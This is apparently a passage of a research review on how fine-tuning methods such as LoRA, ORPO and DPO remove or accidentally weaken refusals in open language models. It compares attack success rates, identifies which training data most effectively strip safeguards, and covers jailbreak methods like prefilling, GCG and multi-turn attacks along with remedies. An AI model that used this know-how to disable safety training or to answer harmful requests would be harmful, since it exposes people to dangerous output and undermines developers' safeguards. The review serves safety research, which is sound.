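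Zhang and colleagues repeated the removal experiment with Shadow Alignment, a public set of 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers, ten for each of ten kinds of harm. They wrote a refusal for each question so that they could also use the set with DPO and ORPO.

The average unsafety score over all methods and models was 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the researchers' own data and 0.29 for the original models. ORPO again scored highest, at 0.61, followed by LoRA at 0.48 and QLoRA at 0.47. The other three methods had little effect, including AdaLoRA, which had worked well on two of the models with the larger dataset.

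ORPO's lead again seems to come from Gemma 2, which it brought to 0.54 while no other method had much effect. If LoRA left Gemma 2 near its original score, LoRA and ORPO both averaged about 0.63 on the other three models. The repeat supports the earlier ranking, but that ranking still seems to depend on one model.

Shadow Alignment is about a quarter of the size of the first dataset. This could explain the weaker results for ORPO and AdaLoRA, which had both improved gradually as the first dataset grew. Size is less likely to explain LoRA's results, because with the first dataset its scores had levelled off at five examples per kind of harm, or 65 in total, which is fewer than Shadow Alignment contains.

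The content of the examples may matter more. Gong and colleagues put the Shadow Alignment questions to three models before any fine-tuning, and Llama 2 already answered 45% of them unsafely, Beaver 30% and Mistral 66%. An example teaches a model little about overriding refusals if the model would have answered the question anyway. On Harmful SafeRLHF, another set of 100 harmful examples, the models gave unsafe answers to 2%, 8% and 34% of the questions before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on that set did more damage to all three.

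They tested this explanation by comparing two subsets of Shadow Alignment with ten examples each. Training Llama 2 on a subset drawn without regard to refusals raised its attack success rate by 6 points. Training it on questions that all three models had refused raised the rate by 47 points, although this result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 22). For Beaver and Mistral, the difference between the subsets was only about 3 points. Both subsets had the same size and source, so the choice of questions probably made a large difference, at least for Llama 2.

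### Similar profiles across kinds of harm

Zhang and colleagues also scored each model on each of the ten kinds of harm in their test. The original models had very different profiles. Mistral was especially unsafe on illegal activity, malware and fraud, while Gemma 2 scored close to zero on all ten. After LoRA training, Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4 had almost the same profile. They were most unsafe on illegal activity, malware, physical harm and fraud, and least unsafe on legal opinions and health advice. ORPO produced similar profiles.

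Zhang and colleagues concluded that the training data determine the profile, since neither the original model nor the method seemed to affect it once removal had succeeded. But all the models faced the same test questions and judges, which could also shape the profile. For example, a model that answers everything may still get a low unsafety score on health advice if most of the health questions have harmless answers. Before any removal training, Mistral was already weak on three of the four kinds of harm on which the altered models were most unsafe, which suggests that the test affects the profile.

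Repeating the experiment with Shadow Alignment gave some evidence that the training data also matter. Training on the first dataset tended to make answers about financial advice less safe, while training on Shadow Alignment had little effect on them, even though both datasets contain examples of financial advice. But the test has only 56 questions on this topic, so a few answers could noticeably change the score.

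Training on one topic also weakens safety on others, so a model's profile does not simply mirror the topics in its training data. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten examples from a single topic and tested it only on other topics. Its attack success rate on those other topics rose by 68 points after training on hate speech, 61 after illegal activity and 53 after physical harm.

### Uniform answers and vulnerable categories

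Zhang and colleagues proposed that some kinds of harm were more vulnerable than others because a model learns unsafe behaviour more easily when the training answers resemble each other. They measured the uniformity of the answers in each category as the average cosine similarity between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect each text's meaning. They report "a positive correlation" between uniformity and vulnerability but give no correlation coefficient, and they do not publish the numerical unsafety scores by category needed to calculate one.

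The next table lists the ten categories that were in both the training data and the test. The last column shows which ones Zhang and colleagues single out as vulnerable or resistant.

| Category | Similarity of training answers | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.795 | Vulnerable |
| Hate speech | 0.736 | |
| Privacy | 0.725 | |
| Fraud | 0.702 | Vulnerable |
| Pornography | 0.685 | |
| Financial advice | 0.681 | |
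| Physical harm | 0.670 | Vulnerable |
| Illegal activity | 0.660 | Vulnerable |
| Health advice | 0.651 | Resistant |
| Legal opinions | 0.636 | Resistant |

Malware fits the claim well, and the two resistant categories rank lowest in similarity. If similarity were unrelated to vulnerability, they would still rank below the four vulnerable categories about one time in 15.

The rest of the table fits less well. Illegal activity was highly vulnerable, but its similarity is only 0.008 above that of health advice, which was resistant. Hate speech and privacy have the most uniform answers after malware, yet Zhang and colleagues do not list them among the most vulnerable categories. They also cite economic harm, which has the least uniform answers of all 13 training categories, as an example of one that is harder to corrupt, but their test contained no economic-harm questions.

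Even a calculated correlation would be weak evidence. With ten categories, it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The categories also differ in the difficulty of their test questions and in how strongly the original models refused them. A better test would keep the questions fixed and vary only how uniform the answers are.

### Three models aligned in different ways

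Gong and colleagues compared three models of about seven billion parameters whose developers had used different methods to teach them to refuse. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-chat with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a large mixture of safety and helpfulness data. A Peking University research group used only RLHF for Beaver's safety training. Mistral AI used SFT for Mistral-7B-Instruct and did not emphasise safety.

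The researchers asked each model 50 harmful questions without a system prompt and used a classifier to decide which answers were harmful. The original models had attack success rates of 2% for Llama 2, 40% for Beaver and 64% for Mistral. The models ranked in the same order when people judged the answers and when the classifier judged answers to a set of 346 questions.

The next table gives attack success rates in percent after SFT with well-tuned LoRA adapters, averaged over three runs.

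| Training data | Llama 2 | Beaver | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2 | 40 | 64 |
| Shadow Alignment, 10 examples | 8 | 48 | 89 |
| Shadow Alignment, 100 examples | 75 | 83 | 89 |
| Harmful SafeRLHF, 100 examples | 88 | 86 | 92 |

Llama 2's safety training held up best against the weakest dataset, the ten Shadow Alignment examples, and made almost no difference against the strongest, Harmful SafeRLHF. The gap between Llama 2 and Mistral was 62 points before fine-tuning, 81 points after Shadow Alignment and 4 points after Harmful SafeRLHF. The differences between three other models also narrowed, with Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B starting at 2%, 6% and 30% and reaching 89%, 86% and 80% after fine-tuning.

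Each approach is represented by one main model, and these models also differ in pretraining, developer and amount of safety data, so the comparison doesn't show that combining SFT with RLHF works better than either alone. Mistral's high starting rate may be due more to its developer having put little emphasis on safety than to SFT.

How well a model resisted an attack also depended on the kind of attack. Model editing, which rewrites specific associations stored in the weights, removed many of Llama 2's refusals but did not make Beaver or Mistral much more harmful. Llama 2 was the safest of the three at the start, but the easiest to alter by editing. The comparison may be unfair, because Mistral had less room to get worse and the researchers reused Llama 2's editing settings for Beaver. The result still resembles that for Gemma 2, which resisted one kind of training but not another.

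These experiments show that a model's starting safety poorly predicts how it will respond to well-tuned SFT. None of them used DPO or ORPO, so they can't show whether the same is true of preference training.

### Retraining on safe answers

Gong and colleagues also tried to repair altered models with SFT on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. The answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that shares some creators with safe-rlhf. They tried this on six altered versions of Llama 2, four of them fine-tuned on harmful examples and two on harmless mathematics problems. Attack success rates ranged from 10% to 90% before the repair and from 61% to 67% after it. The two versions trained on mathematics had started at 10%, so the attempted repair made them far more harmful.

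The final score seems to depend mainly on the data used for the repair, as with ORPO and safe-rlhf on Gemma 2. But the model matters too. Mistral ended between 75% and 78% after SFT on the same safe answers.

It is surprising that imitating answers from PKU-SafeRLHF did so much harm, since the dataset labels each answer as safe in its own right, not just as safer than another. Many of these answers may discuss a harmful question without giving anything dangerous, and a model that learns to do this instead of refusing might then give a harmful answer to a different question. The settings may also have been too aggressive, since the repair cut the mathematics scores of the two harmlessly fine-tuned versions to 9% and 6%, compared with 23% for the original Llama 2.

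A second repair method trained the altered model, without using any answers, to represent 50 harmful questions internally as the original model had. After harmful fine-tuning, this repair lowered Llama 2's attack success rate to between 0% and 26%, but Mistral's stayed above 80%. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's limited safety training, which left the method with little to restore.

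### The last text in pretraining

The comparisons so far involve finished models that differ in many ways. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) changed only one part of a model's training. They started with an early version of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters, after it had trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on a further 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

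All six copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs, which were meant to make answers more helpful, not to remove refusals. Lu and colleagues ran SFT and DPO with three random seeds and measured how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO.

After SFT, the copy trained on web text refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The two drops differed by 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds.

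To test whether the order mattered, they trained two more copies of the model on safety text and filtered web text, one in each order. The table shows how many points the refusal rate on each set of harmful prompts fell during DPO.

| Test | Web text only | Safety text only | Safety text, then filtered web text | Filtered web text, then safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
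| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |

Safety text protected refusals only when it came last. Its content also mattered. Text about values and rules for AI systems gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the model was probably not just memorising those phrases.

The result held in several other tests. With Pythia, another model of the same size, the copy trained on web text lost 25.3 points and the copy trained on safety text lost 10.5, although the two copies did not start equally safe. Safety text also reduced the loss when reinforcement learning on arithmetic replaced DPO. The seeds vary only SFT and later stages, so they do not measure how much the result would change if the final stretch of pretraining were repeated.

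The protection was not very selective, because the copy trained on safety text also kept more of its refusals to harmless prompts that look dangerous. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, so an unsafety score like the one Zhang and colleagues used might have shown little benefit. The effect also shrank as safety text made up a smaller share of all pretraining, from 9.1 points at about 1% to 3.0 points at 0.1% and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. In the last case, the model had already trained on four trillion tokens.

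In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Starting after 20% was among the best choices both before and after later fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, so waiting longer was not always better. In all three cases, however, the safety data stayed in the mixture until the end of pretraining. The result can still be reconciled with the previous study's if safety data need to be present at the end but can also be introduced earlier.

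### What remains unknown about Gemma 2

Lu and colleagues' experiment shows that two models can refuse equally often but respond differently to the same DPO because their earlier training data differed. Earlier training data could also explain Gemma 2's resistance to SFT adapters, but nobody outside Google can check. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in safety data explain why their four models responded so differently. They could not test this because the developers do not publish the data or the details of their filtering.

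Public descriptions of training are too general to explain why LoRA removed most of GLM-4's refusals but very few of Gemma 2's. The models' developers, Zhipu AI and Google DeepMind, both report filtering their pretraining data and using human feedback. Gemma 2's low starting score is not enough to explain the difference either, because Llama 2 started about as low in Gong and colleagues' tests, and well-tuned LoRA still removed most of its refusals.

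Other evidence suggests that Gemma 2 is unusual. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used QLoRA to fine-tune 24 open models from eight series on datasets in which at most 2% of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour more readily than smaller ones, but in the Gemma 2 series the larger models were probably less affected. This finding is tentative because each series had only three models on average, but it suggests that smaller Gemma 2 models may not share the resistance of the nine-billion-parameter model.

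Researchers could narrow down the cause without Google's data. They could use a public dataset to teach the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 and another developer's model to refuse, and then try to remove the refusals from both. If the refusals were still harder to remove from Gemma 2, the cause would more likely be its pretraining or architecture than Google's safety data. They would also need to try a range of LoRA settings on each model.

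## When preference training weakens refusals by accident

DPO can weaken refusals even when a developer is trying to strengthen them. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced this to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely even as the loss falls.

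### How a chosen answer can lose probability

The DPO loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely overall. Other answers then gain the probability that these two have lost.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as a refusal in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The DPO loss is the same in both cases.

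Other researchers had already seen chosen answers lose probability and attributed this to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the answers or the SFT stage that usually comes before DPO. Later work derived the effect in other ways. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the chosen answer may become less likely when the two answers are similar. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm is steepest near zero, so the rejected answer can come to dominate training as it becomes less likely.

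### One prompt and two one-word answers

Razin and colleagues removed most of the suspected causes by training on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They ran DPO for 100 steps after a short SFT stage, repeated this with ten different prompts, and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column lists tokens with a different meaning that had some of the largest probability gains in at least one run.

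| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

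When the two answers had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to harmless variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average within five steps, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most in all eight stable runs.

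The reversal did not last. By step 25, "no" and "No" with a leading space had together gained 0.99 in probability in OLMo-1B, leaving almost none for Yes. In Gemma-2B, Yes or Yeah was among the three tokens that gained most in at most three of ten runs, and No ended far more likely than before DPO. Llama-3-8B recovered in the same way with Sure. These runs show that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer even with a single example, but not that the model usually stays there.

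### Why the opposite answer can gain

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. This score is the token's logit. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings, $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. This raises or lowers the logit of every other token according to how well its unembedding aligns with that difference.

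Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. No is (2, 1), Never is (2, 3) and Yes is (−2, 0). No minus Never is (0, −2). The negation that the two words share cancels out, so the step only reduces emphasis. Moving the hidden embedding by half that difference lowers the logit of No by 1 and that of Never by 3, and leaves Yes unchanged. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes become 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24. The model now prefers No to Never more strongly, which lowers the loss, but it is also more likely to answer Yes.

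The example leaves out that the same step also changes the token vectors, which pushes the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, training on a single one-token pair can never make the chosen token less likely. This is why the chosen answer became more likely when the three logits in the earlier example could move freely. The proof also counts against Ren and Sutherland's explanation of displacement as a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the rejected answer shifts probability to answers that were already likely. They analysed a model with fixed embeddings, where displacement can't happen.

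In real models, the difference between the two vectors was also mostly perpendicular to the chosen token's vector. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the part along the vector for No had length 0.16, and the perpendicular part had length 3.14. The perpendicular part was larger for all six pairs in the table, including the three that caused only benign displacement, so its size helps explain how an opposite answer can gain probability but does not predict when this will happen.

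### The CHES score

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the token vectors. Razin and colleagues combined them into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which estimates how much a pair will contribute to displacement. Let $h_k^+$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, and $h_k^-$ the same for the rejected answer. Then

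$$\text{CHES}(y^+,y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k^+,\; \sum_{k} h_k^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_k^+ \Big\|^2 .$$

The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score means that the model represents the answers more similarly and that the chosen one is more likely to lose probability.

The formula has the same form as the gradient condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, but uses sums of embeddings instead of gradients. The embeddings take less compute because they require only one forward pass per answer.

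The theory behind the score makes a large simplification by treating every hidden embedding as a separate quantity that training can adjust directly. In a real network, the embeddings all come from the same parameters, so changing one changes others. The theory also describes only the direction of change at a given moment. To derive the score, Razin and colleagues set the coefficient on each pair of embeddings to one, although only about 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models they checked.

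The CHES score still predicted displacement well in practice. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and it rose in the low-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between a pair's answers and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

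CHES scores also depend on length. Almost all the embeddings in these models have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms and raises the score. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version that averages the embeddings instead of summing them.

### Training a model only to refuse

The refusal experiment used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If exactly one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model picked the better one.

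The two models had already learned to refuse most of these requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those pairs, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The judge counted refusals and did not rate harmfulness, so some of the new answers may have been useless or evasive. But in the examples Razin and colleagues print, the models comply.

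Some pairs contained two answers that were not refusals, and training on these pairs taught the model to write one of them. This could have explained the drop in refusals, so Razin and colleagues also trained on each kind of pair separately. Refusals fell just as they had with the full dataset, even when every pair contained two refusals. Choosing at random between two answers of the same kind also made little difference.

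The result depends on a common way of building preference data. Developers often sample both answers from the model they are about to train, and a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably will mostly produce pairs of refusals. A safer starting model therefore produces fewer pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

### Two remedies

Razin and colleagues first tried filtering, keeping only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, which tended to have high scores. Their other remedy was to add an SFT term to the DPO loss. They also tried a separate "gold" dataset that paired a refusal with a non-refusal for every prompt, using human-labelled answers from many different models.

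The table shows the average change in the log probability of the chosen answers.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +28.6 | +20.2 | Did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −27.7 | −45.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | Did not fall |

Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen answers still became much less likely. The models must have shifted probability from the chosen refusals to other refusals, so this displacement was benign. The SFT term made the chosen answers much more likely but improved safety less. A developer who tracks only the probability of the chosen answers would therefore pick the SFT term, the less effective remedy.

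The SFT term may have helped less because it left the training data unchanged. When both responses in a pair are refusals, the term makes the preferred one more likely, but DPO still makes the other less likely. Razin and colleagues tried three weights for the term and chose one based on how often the trained model refused, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation.

The comparison lacks a control trained on a random 5% of the pairs. Training on so few pairs might have avoided most of the damage regardless of which pairs were chosen, although that would not explain why refusals rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again above that share.

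ORPO includes an SFT term, so it might resist this failure better than DPO, but Razin and colleagues did not test it.

Later work suggests that an SFT term does not always prevent large losses in accuracy. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on preference pairs about company filings, using a length-normalised form of DPO with an SFT term. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on extracting facts from filings, 3.5 points on writing tool calls and 30 points on sorting requests into five categories.

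The preference data contained no sorting examples. An SFT term can therefore keep the chosen answers likely without protecting everything else the model has learned. But Yuan did not study refusals and had no run without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show how much damage the term prevented.

Filtering throws data away. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the similar pairs but train on them without the DPO loss. They make small random changes to the model's weights, check whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into a direction for updating the weights. The method improved several models on tests of general answer quality, and checks on individual pairs suggested that it reduced displacement. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the refusal experiment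 with it.

### Later attempts to teach refusals with DPO

Razin and colleagues did not claim that DPO always weakens refusals, and developers have since used DPO to teach refusals, with mixed results. In the Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, DPO left refusals of harmful prompts intact. The study's preference pairs set a refusal against a compliant answer, a contrast that most of Razin and colleagues' pairs lacked.

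DPO can also leave a model's behaviour unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach refusals to a small Brazilian Portuguese model, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. One attempt paired a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had given. The model learned to separate the two answers in almost every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

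The loss measures change from the reference model, which may explain why training looked so successful. The reported margin was 1.0 with $\beta=0.1$. If that figure includes $\beta$, as it usually does in training software, the refusal became about 22,000 times more likely relative to the harmful answer. A refusal that was initially a million times less likely than the harmful answer would still be about 45 times less likely after training. Ratios of this size are common for whole answers because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

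The source of the refusals can matter too. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), using human-written refusals as the chosen answers made a model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The model had assigned these refusals a very low probability. The side effects did not appear when the developers instead used refusals that the model had written on instruction.

The contrast within a pair probably matters more for keeping refusals than who wrote the answers, which would explain the apparent conflict between this result and the refusal experiment. In that experiment, training on the model's own answers weakened refusals, while answers from other models worked well. But most of the self-written pairs contained two answers of the same kind, whereas the gold pairs always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Razin and colleagues tested refusals only on unsafe prompts, so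 they would not have detected over-refusal from the gold pairs.

Even when DPO strengthens refusals, the improvement may be small. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to teach models to refuse attacks that look like harmless requests to use software tools. Most of the models improved, but by the strictest measure the best one, Llama-3.1-8B, refused only a third of the test attacks.

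### Dual-objective optimisation

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that the DPO loss itself is poorly suited to teaching refusals, for two reasons. First, DPO's gradient shrinks once the model separates the two answers better than the reference does, so training may stop before a refusal becomes likely enough. Second, DPO does not penalise answers outside the pair, and a step that favours the refusal may make some of them more likely too.

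How serious the first criticism is depends on $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5, at which the gradient's weight falls to 0.1 once the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has grown 81-fold. With the more common value of 0.1, the gradient weakens far more slowly. The second criticism applies at any $\beta$ and concerns the same weakness that allows likelihood displacement.

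Their alternative, called DOOR, replaces the comparison between answers with two separate goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta\big(y^+ \mid x,\, y^-_{<k}\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

The first term is SFT on a refusal, $y^+$, placed after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, $y^-_{<k}$. It trains the model to stop and refuse even if it has begun to comply. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model, and its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Because the refusal has its own SFT term, suppressing the harmful answer is not enough to minimise the whole loss. Training also includes ordinary SFT on harmless requests to preserve general ability.

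A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It identifies them as tokens to which a safer model, such as one trained with DPO, assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does.

The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for wording that gets past refusals, and multi-turn attacks lead up to a harmful request over several messages. The first four columns show attack success rates, so lower is better. The last column shows the refusal rate on XSTest, which the researchers use to measure over-refusal.

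| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.307 | 0.198 | 0.521 | 0.409 |
| SFT on refusals after harmful openings | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.511 | 0.396 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.456 |
| DOOR | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.489 | 0.407 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.447 | 0.440 |

DOOR beat DPO on every measure, but most of its advantage against prefilling came from SFT, which alone cut the attack success rate to 0.071. Against GCG and AutoDAN, SFT and DPO did about equally well, and DOOR lowered the success rate by roughly another third. None of the methods helped much against multi-turn attacks. W-DOOR was the most robust overall, but it refused more often than DOOR on XSTest.

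The results for Gemma-2-2B were similar except on multi-turn attacks, where DPO did better than DOOR (0.446 against 0.525) and W-DOOR did best (0.347). DPO also reduced the model's general ability the most. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 0.536 to 0.478 with DPO, and to 0.504 with DOOR.

Here, unlike in Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO made both models safer than they were originally. The pairs probably explain this result too, again because of what they contrasted: each one set a safe answer against a harmful one. Even so, DPO lowered the probability of the safe answers' tokens after a harmful opening. Training on the filtered pairs had also made the model safer while lowering the probability of the chosen answers.

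### Reducing over-refusal

Developers also use preference training to stop models from declining harmless requests, and this can weaken refusals in general. In Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, preference tuning meant to reduce over-refusal in Llama-3.1 8B cut the over-refusal rate from 8.8% to 0.4% but raised compliance with harmful requests from 11.3% to 87.3%. DPO is therefore not inherently weak at removing refusals, despite its low scores in Zhang and colleagues' removal experiment.

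DPO made the Hausa model refuse fewer harmless prompts without weakening its refusals of harmful ones, so such a large loss of safety is not inevitable. A developer who trains a model to refuse less often has to test it on both harmful and harmless requests to see which refusals have weakened.

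## DPO and ORPO compared in ordinary and safety training

Most people fine-tune a model to improve it at some task, not to change its refusals. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives in this situation. After long training, the models trained with ORPO were the hardest to trick into harmful answers, while those trained with DPO were little harder to trick than those trained with SFT. Experiments meant to make a model safer have given conflicting results about the two methods, and in two of them DPO did much better than ORPO.

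### Six objectives on ordinary tasks

Vennemeyer and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. They compared six training objectives: SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model (KL regularisation), training with tags that mark answers as safe or unsafe (conditional fine-tuning), and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request and not to prompts in general. Each run ended after a fixed number of tokens, between 25,000 and 800,000.

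The safety test placed harmful requests inside five simple jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play an unrestricted assistant, and a classifier judged the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, the attack success rate hardly differed between objectives up to 50,000 tokens. With more training, it rose fastest for SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO had the lowest rate, 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5%, a trade-off most developers would probably prefer.

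Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 series broadly followed the same pattern. After 25,000 tokens, the choice of model affected the results more than the choice of objective. By 400,000 tokens, the results had begun to group by objective, and ORPO and inoculation prompting did best.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also checked whether the models increasingly gave answers typical of a narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic character. At 400,000 tokens and above, this tendency grew clearly with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not with ORPO or KL regularisation.

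### How large ORPO's advantage was

The next table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 in percent, averaged over all training budgets. The margins of error are between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
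| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| KL regularisation | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

ORPO clearly outperforms DPO only on mathematics, where its average is 2.3 points lower. On the other three tasks, the two methods differ by at most 0.6 points, well within the margins of error. Averaging over budgets could hide an advantage that appears only late in training, and Vennemeyer and colleagues report lower rates for ORPO at large budgets on legal reasoning too.

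The averages do not fit some of their other conclusions well. They describe DPO as consistently more vulnerable across tasks, but it had the second-lowest rate on engineering. KL regularisation, which they say limits the damage, had the highest rate on mathematics. ORPO's rate of 8.7% at 800,000 tokens is above its average of 6.8%. If both figures cover the same attacks, ORPO slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it.

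Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones, so DPO and ORPO provided some safety training along with the task, an advantage SFT lacked. ORPO's lead over SFT may come partly from those examples, but they can't explain its lead over DPO, which used them too. The researchers do not say how they produced unsafe answers to school mathematics problems.

The amount of training may not have been equal either. If the tokens of rejected answers counted towards the budget, DPO and ORPO trained on only about half as many problems as SFT. The ORPO model would then have learned less mathematics and had less opportunity to lose its refusals. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead attribute its low accuracy at small budgets to the difficulty of training towards two goals at once. That seems less likely, because they gave ORPO's preference term a weight of only 0.05, and the term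 contributes little when the model already assigns the rejected answer a very low probability.

Their equations raise a more basic doubt about what they compared. They define

$$\Delta_\theta = \log p_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

and then give the DPO loss as $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$ and the ORPO loss as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. The first has no reference model, and the second has neither odds nor length normalisation. If they used these losses as printed, both methods had nearly the same preference term, and the main difference was that "ORPO" also had an SFT term. The experiment would then be a good test of adding an SFT term, but not a test of standard DPO. If they used a standard software library, the equations are only a simplification. The paper links to no code, so readers can't check which is the case.

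### Safety training on LLaMA-7B

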